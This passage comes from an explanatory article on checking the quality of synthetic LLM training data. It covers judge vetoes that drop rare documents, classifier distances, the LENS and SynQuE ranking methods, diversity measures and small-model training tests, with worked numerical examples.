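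A veto makes this bias stronger. Suppose 5% of good documents are unusual, and each judge passes 97% of ordinary good documents but only 77% of unusual ones. Each judge's overall TPR is still 96%. If any of three independent judges can veto a document, 91% of the ordinary good documents survive but only 46% of the unusual ones, and the unusual share falls from 5% of all good documents to 2.6% of those that survive. The overall TPR is then 89%, and a developer who checks only that figure would miss the loss of more than half the unusual documents. The developer can detect it by having people read some of the rejected documents and measuring the TPR separately for rare topics and styles.

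## Trials of comparison with held-out references and whole-corpus checks

A strict filter can remove most of a dataset's rare topics while every document it keeps still looks fine. To detect the loss, a developer has to compare the dataset with something outside it, such as a held-out reference. For the German-law questions, the reference could be questions that clients have sent to law firms. The developer can compare the two sets one pair of documents at a time, train a classifier to tell them apart, or calculate summary measures for each set.

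### Blind side-by-side comparison

In a blind comparison, a person or an LLM judge reads one real and one synthetic document on the same topic, in random order, and tries to pick the real one. If the two kinds look alike, the reader will be right about half the time. Small tests detect only large differences. For example, 60 correct answers in 100 pairs give a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 69% for the reader's accuracy.

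Asking an LLM judge which document is better is a riskier test. In the blogger's experiment, the judge rarely preferred the human text.

Length can also reveal which text is synthetic. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human answers with answers by 12 LLMs to the same kinds of question. The LLM answers were about three times as long on average, so a reader could often identify the synthetic one by picking the longer text.

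An LLM can try to spot synthetic text without a real document for comparison. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which failed to recognise 4.2% of a smaller Gemini model's replies as LLM-written. After the smaller model had trained on cleaned-up posts from the internet forum 4chan, the miss rate rose to 31%. The replies had become more human in style, which does not make them better in quality.

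### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A classifier can find differences that a reader would miss. Suppose a developer has 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic legal questions. The developer converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a simple classifier on 800 questions of each kind and tests it on the other 400.

If the classifier gets 200 of the 400 right (50%), it does no better than chance. This means it can't tell the two sets apart, though another classifier might.

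If the classifier gets 380 right (95%), the sets differ systematically, but the difference may not matter for training. Every synthetic question might end with a line break, or the synthetic set might have no questions about tenancy. The developer can remove a suspected feature from both sets and retrain the classifier. If removing the line breaks lowers accuracy from 95% to 55%, they accounted for most of the difference.

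Researchers often convert the classifier's error rate into a distance, called the proxy A-distance:

distance = 1 − 2 × error rate

The separability score, 2 × accuracy − 1, is 0 when the classifier is 50% accurate and 0.90 when it is 95% accurate. With equal numbers of real and synthetic documents, the score equals the classifier's Youden's J. A high J is good in a quality judge, but here it means that the synthetic data is easy to recognise.

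### Ranking datasets without labels

*SynQuE* (Chen and Zhong, November 2025) tested whether such distances predict how useful a dataset is. The task is to rank several synthetic datasets by how well a model trained on each one does on real test data. The ranking can use only a small sample of real inputs without labels, such as tweets not marked as positive or negative.

Besides the classifier distance, they tried three established measures:

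- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²)** adds the average similarity within the real set to that within the synthetic set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. It is zero when the sets match.
- **Mean distance to medoids** groups the synthetic documents into clusters and measures how far they lie from the most central document of their cluster. It measures variety and ignores the real sample.
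- **MAUVE** penalises a synthetic set both for text that is unlikely in the real set and for kinds of real text that it lacks.

Chen and Zhong also designed a score called LENS, in which LLMs take the place of the classifier:

1. A reasoning model reads samples from both sets and lists up to ten similarities and ten differences. It lists the differences twice, with the sets in opposite orders, because the order can change the list.
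2. A smaller model reads one document with each list. It rates from 0 to 4 how likely the document is to be real and, separately, how likely it is to be synthetic.
3. A program divides each rating by the average rating that real documents received for the same question. This corrects for a model that favours certain ratings whatever it reads.
4. The program divides the adjusted "real" rating by the sum of the adjusted "real" and "synthetic" ratings. This corrects for a model that calls the same document very likely real and very likely synthetic.
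5. The program averages the results for the two lists, to correct for the order of the sets.

Suppose a synthetic document is rated 3 for "real" and 2 for "synthetic", while real documents average 3.5 and 1. Dividing each rating by the real documents' average gives 0.86 and 2, so the result is 0.86 ÷ 2.86, or 0.30. The raw ratings would have given 0.60. If the other list gives 0.40, the document scores 0.35, the average of the two results, compared with 0.5 for a typical real document. The final LENS score averages these scores over the synthetic documents, together with matching scores for how synthetic the real documents look.

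To find out how well the measures worked, Chen and Zhong trained models on all the datasets. They then took the three datasets that each measure ranked highest and averaged the resulting models' scores:

| Datasets chosen by | Sentiment of financial tweets | Questions turned into database queries | Image recognition | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (average of all) | 49.6 | 37.8 | 56.9 | 25.8 |
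| Classifier distance | 55.3 | 42.0 | 56.5 | 25.7 |
| MMD² | 54.7 | 42.9 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Distance to medoids | 54.2 | 43.0 | 54.7 | 25.8 |
| MAUVE | 54.6 | 43.8 | 56.9 | 26.3 |
| LENS, 32-billion-parameter scorer | 52.0 | 42.0 | 57.6 | 26.3 |

Every measure helped on tweets and database queries. The gain in the abstract, from 30.4% to 38.4%, is the best result on one of three databases, and the average gain across the three was 4 to 6 points. On images and web navigation, selection changed results little and sometimes made them worse.

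The rank correlations between the measures and real performance show the same pattern. They ranged from 0.38 to 0.68 on tweets and from 0.41 to 0.55 on database queries, but reached at most 0.33 on images and 0.15 on web navigation. Chen and Zhong recommend LENS for complex tasks such as web navigation, where it had the highest correlation. But that correlation was still weak, and MMD² chose slightly better datasets. On tweets, the best predictor was the distance to medoids, which doesn't use the real sample.

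The size of the real sample also mattered. On database queries, the classifier distance's average correlation rose from 0.16 with 25 real questions to 0.46 with 30 and 0.59 with 50. The large jump from five extra questions suggests that the correlations are quite uncertain.

The debiasing steps raised the correlation for five of the seven scoring models on database queries, but lowered it for six of eight on tweets. GPT-4.1's correlation on tweets fell from 0.28 to 0.07. Chen and Zhong suggest that stronger models are already well calibrated on simple tasks, so the correction only adds noise.

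The measures also can't detect wrong labels, because they compare only inputs. A synthetic set of tweets would get the same score with every label wrong as with every label right.

### Measures of diversity

Summary measures can reveal repetition, which a judge that reads one document at a time cannot see. Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026), in *Invent a Dataset*, use the first two measures in this table, along with the share of exact duplicates and a different score based on embeddings:

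| Measure | What it calculates | Sign of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram diversity | Distinct sequences of n words ÷ all such sequences, added up for n = 1 to 4 | Low |
| Compression ratio | Size of the text ÷ its size after compression | High |
| Embedding distance | Average distance between the embeddings of two documents | Low |
| Near-duplicate rate | Share of documents that overlap heavily with another | High |

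Consider a toy corpus of three sentences:

- A: possession passes to the heir
- B: possession passes to the tenant
- C: the heir pays the rent

They contain 15 words, eight of them distinct, and 12 pairs of neighbouring words, also with eight distinct. The n-gram diversity is

8/15 + 8/12 + 7/9 + 5/6 = 2.81

out of a maximum of 4. If a copy of A replaced C, it would fall to 1.76. Larger corpora repeat more words simply because they are larger, so developers should compare samples of the same size. Singh and colleagues always use 2,000 prompts.

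A common measure of near-duplication is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) removes documents until no two have an estimated similarity above 0.4. If the items are single words, A and B share four of six distinct words and have a similarity of 0.67, so a filter with this threshold would keep only one of them. Only A states the law correctly, but the filter might keep B.

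Word-based measures also miss repetition that uses different words. "The person who inherits becomes the possessor" repeats A with almost none of its vocabulary. Embeddings can detect this repetition, but an average distance doesn't show how the documents are spread out. If a dataset consists of 50 copies of one document and 50 copies of another, with a distance of 1 between the two, the average distance between pairs is 0.51, the same as for 100 different documents that are all 0.51 apart.

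Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, propose a measure that separates these cases. It connects all the documents with the shortest possible network of links and calculates

PLDiv = ¼ × sum of the squared link lengths

The two piles of copies score 0.25 because only one link has any length. The 100 different documents score about 6.3. Adding exact copies never changes the score, so a developer should also report the duplicate rate.

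### Clusters in synthetic conversations

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board to remove the offensive content. They also had it write 100,000 conversations from a prompt alone.

| Set | Average toxicity | Average overlap between two documents (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 0.19 | 0.0037 |
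| Rewritten messages | 0.13 | 0.0038 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.14 | 0.0120 |

The rewritten and synthetic sets looked equally good on toxicity, but the synthetic conversations shared about three times as many word pairs with one another as the rewritten ones did. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the synthetic conversations occupied a separate region and formed several dense clusters not found in the original or rewritten messages.

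The separate region is weak evidence of a problem, since general conversations naturally differ from political posts. The dense clusters are stronger evidence, although a two-dimensional map can distort how close documents are.

Even small overlap figures can matter, because averaging over all pairs dilutes the effect of clusters. If 10,000 documents consisted of 100 groups of 100 identical ones, only 1% of pairs would match, and the average overlap would rise by only about 0.01. But the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour would be zero, which would reveal the copies.

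Rewriting real documents preserves their variety because each output starts from a different input. Repeating one prompt reduces variety, as Lingo and Chhajer found with exam questions. Singh and colleagues found almost no diversity when models wrote medical questions one at a time, and the most when each request asked for as many questions as would fit. They work for a company that was testing its own product, but this comparison involved only other companies' models.

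Developers can also use embeddings to remove repetition. *Less is More* (Tavakkol, Springer and colleagues, 2025) linked documents with similar embeddings, then repeatedly picked the one with the most links to documents not yet represented. A text classifier trained on this selection did better than one trained on the full synthetic set. Results were best when the selection represented 70–90% of the documents. The rest were mostly outliers, so this method could remove rare but valuable topics, just as a strict veto can.

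### Several generators instead of one

Using several generators may make a dataset more like human text. Schaffelder and Gatt trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on answers from either one LLM or four LLMs of similar size. They measured each model's perplexity on about 1,500 human answers it had not seen. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

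Both models predicted human answers better after training on four sources than after training on one or with no extra training. The larger model did about as well with one source as with no extra training.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the single source was always a Llama model, which had the same design as the model being trained. The four sources added text from unrelated models, which may have helped because it was unfamiliar. Training on a single unrelated source would separate the effect of variety from that of unfamiliarity.

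A model that predicts human text better also does not necessarily perform better on a task. For database queries, Chen and Zhong trained a model on each dataset and ranked the datasets by the models' perplexity on real questions. The average correlation between this ranking and real performance was about −0.1.

The size of the diversity gap between human and synthetic answers depended on which measure Schaffelder and Gatt used. On a word-overlap measure where 100 means no overlap, human answers scored 89 and synthetic ones about 80. The average embedding distance differed far less, at 0.97 for human answers and 0.95 for synthetic ones. A developer who calculated only the embedding distance might have concluded that the synthetic answers were as varied as the human ones.

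### Training a small model on the data

The most direct test is to train a model on the data and measure its performance on real tasks. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, did this for many kinds of rewritten web text. For each kind, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 21 billion tokens, usually half synthetic and half ordinary web text. They averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

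Two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, turned web pages into mathematics problems with solutions. In the sample that Niklaus and colleagues examined, all of Qwen's outputs had the required parts, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Models trained on SmolLM2's data still scored higher, averaging 16.55 over four formats compared with 14.49 for Qwen's, although a per-document judge would probably have favored Qwen's data.

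Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to "template collapse", in which very consistent outputs leave a model little to learn. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, 115 of Qwen's began with the same text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Variety may not be the whole explanation, because SmolLM2's training had included rewriting tasks. Across their experiments, the correlation between consistent formatting and performance was only −0.29. They didn't test whether removing the incomplete solutions would have further improved SmolLM2's data.

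These tests take a lot of compute. Each run used 64 Nvidia H100 chips, and a rough calculation from the model's size suggests 100 to 200 chip-hours in total. Every further dataset or repetition needs another run. Fine-tuning an existing model on a few thousand examples takes far less compute, but it addresses a narrower question.

The scores also vary by chance, moving by 0.16 to 0.49 points when only the random starting point and the order of the data changed. If these figures are standard deviations, two single runs must differ by more than about 0.4 to 1.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gain of about 5 points from synthetic data in those repeated runs is clearly real, but the gap between tutorials (14.30) and FAQs (14.45) could easily be chance.

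Training settings can even reverse a result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web dataset with a version that had stricter removal of duplicates. The original looked better at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and the stricter version looked better at a slightly higher one. For a single step with learning rate η, the change in test loss is approximately

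−η × A + ½η² × B

where A measures how well the training data pushes the model in the right direction and B depends on how sharply the loss curves. At a very small η, the first term dominates, so the comparison mainly reflects the data.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a very low learning rate for such tests. At that rate, rankings of 23 datasets from a 125-million-parameter model closely matched those from a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset (rank correlation above 0.95). At the usual rate, the rankings often disagreed. The 23 datasets differed mainly in sources, filtering and duplicates, so the method may work less well for comparing synthetic datasets.

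Small models are otherwise a reasonable guide to how training data will affect large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally had similar effects on small and large models, even with a 175-fold difference in computing power. The effects sometimes differed when the small model was much smaller than the large one.

The test questions also have to be independent of the generators. Singh and colleagues point out that questions taken from one generator's output would favour the model trained on that generator's data. They used real medical questions instead, but an LLM judge ranked the answers, so the result still depends on that judge.

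### Unsuitable references

Comparing synthetic data with real text can mislead when the real text is unrepresentative. For example, questions sent to law firms would underrepresent people who can't afford a lawyer, and a developer who selects the synthetic data most similar to those questions will reproduce the gap. Chen and Zhong warn of this and recommend auditing the real sample before using it.

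The generator may also have seen the reference. If it copies the real questions, a classifier can't tell the two sets apart, and the dataset scores very well even though it adds nothing new. Lago and colleagues therefore remove synthetic documents that closely match any document in the human dataset they used for prompt examples. This catches copied wording but not close paraphrases. Text written after the generator's training ended is a safer reference.

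A perfect match with real text in style and topic is weak evidence that a synthetic answer is correct. A wrong answer about inheritance can look exactly like a right one, and real text contains mistakes too. A single reference answer can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. A large reference set avoids that problem by including a range of acceptable texts, but comparison with it cannot establish whether a particular synthetic answer is true.

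### Synthetic data that differs on purpose

Developers sometimes want synthetic data to look unlike real text. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, the best ordinary web dataset scored 13.77. When mixed with web text, web pages rewritten as mathematics problems scored 15.31 and those rewritten as tables scored 14.83. A classifier could presumably tell either format from ordinary web text easily, so its accuracy would approach 100% on data that improves training.

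However, models trained on the table mixture were worse at choosing a sensible continuation for a text than those trained on the best web dataset. Leaving out the ordinary web text lowered the overall score for tutorials from 14.30 to 12.32, but lowered the score for mathematics problems only from 15.31 to 15.20.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* also found that models trained only on synthetic textbooks were worse at predicting many other kinds of text. Mixtures with about 30% rephrased web text worked well. Datology AI, a company that sells data curation, reports that matching the style of training data to the model's intended use helps only modestly. People mostly use LLMs for chat, but conversations make up less than 5% of web text. Adding more conversations to the training data brought diminishing returns.

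A developer who turns web pages into tables should ignore layout when comparing the two and check whether they cover the same topics. Extracting and comparing the facts in each would also show which ones were lost in the conversion.
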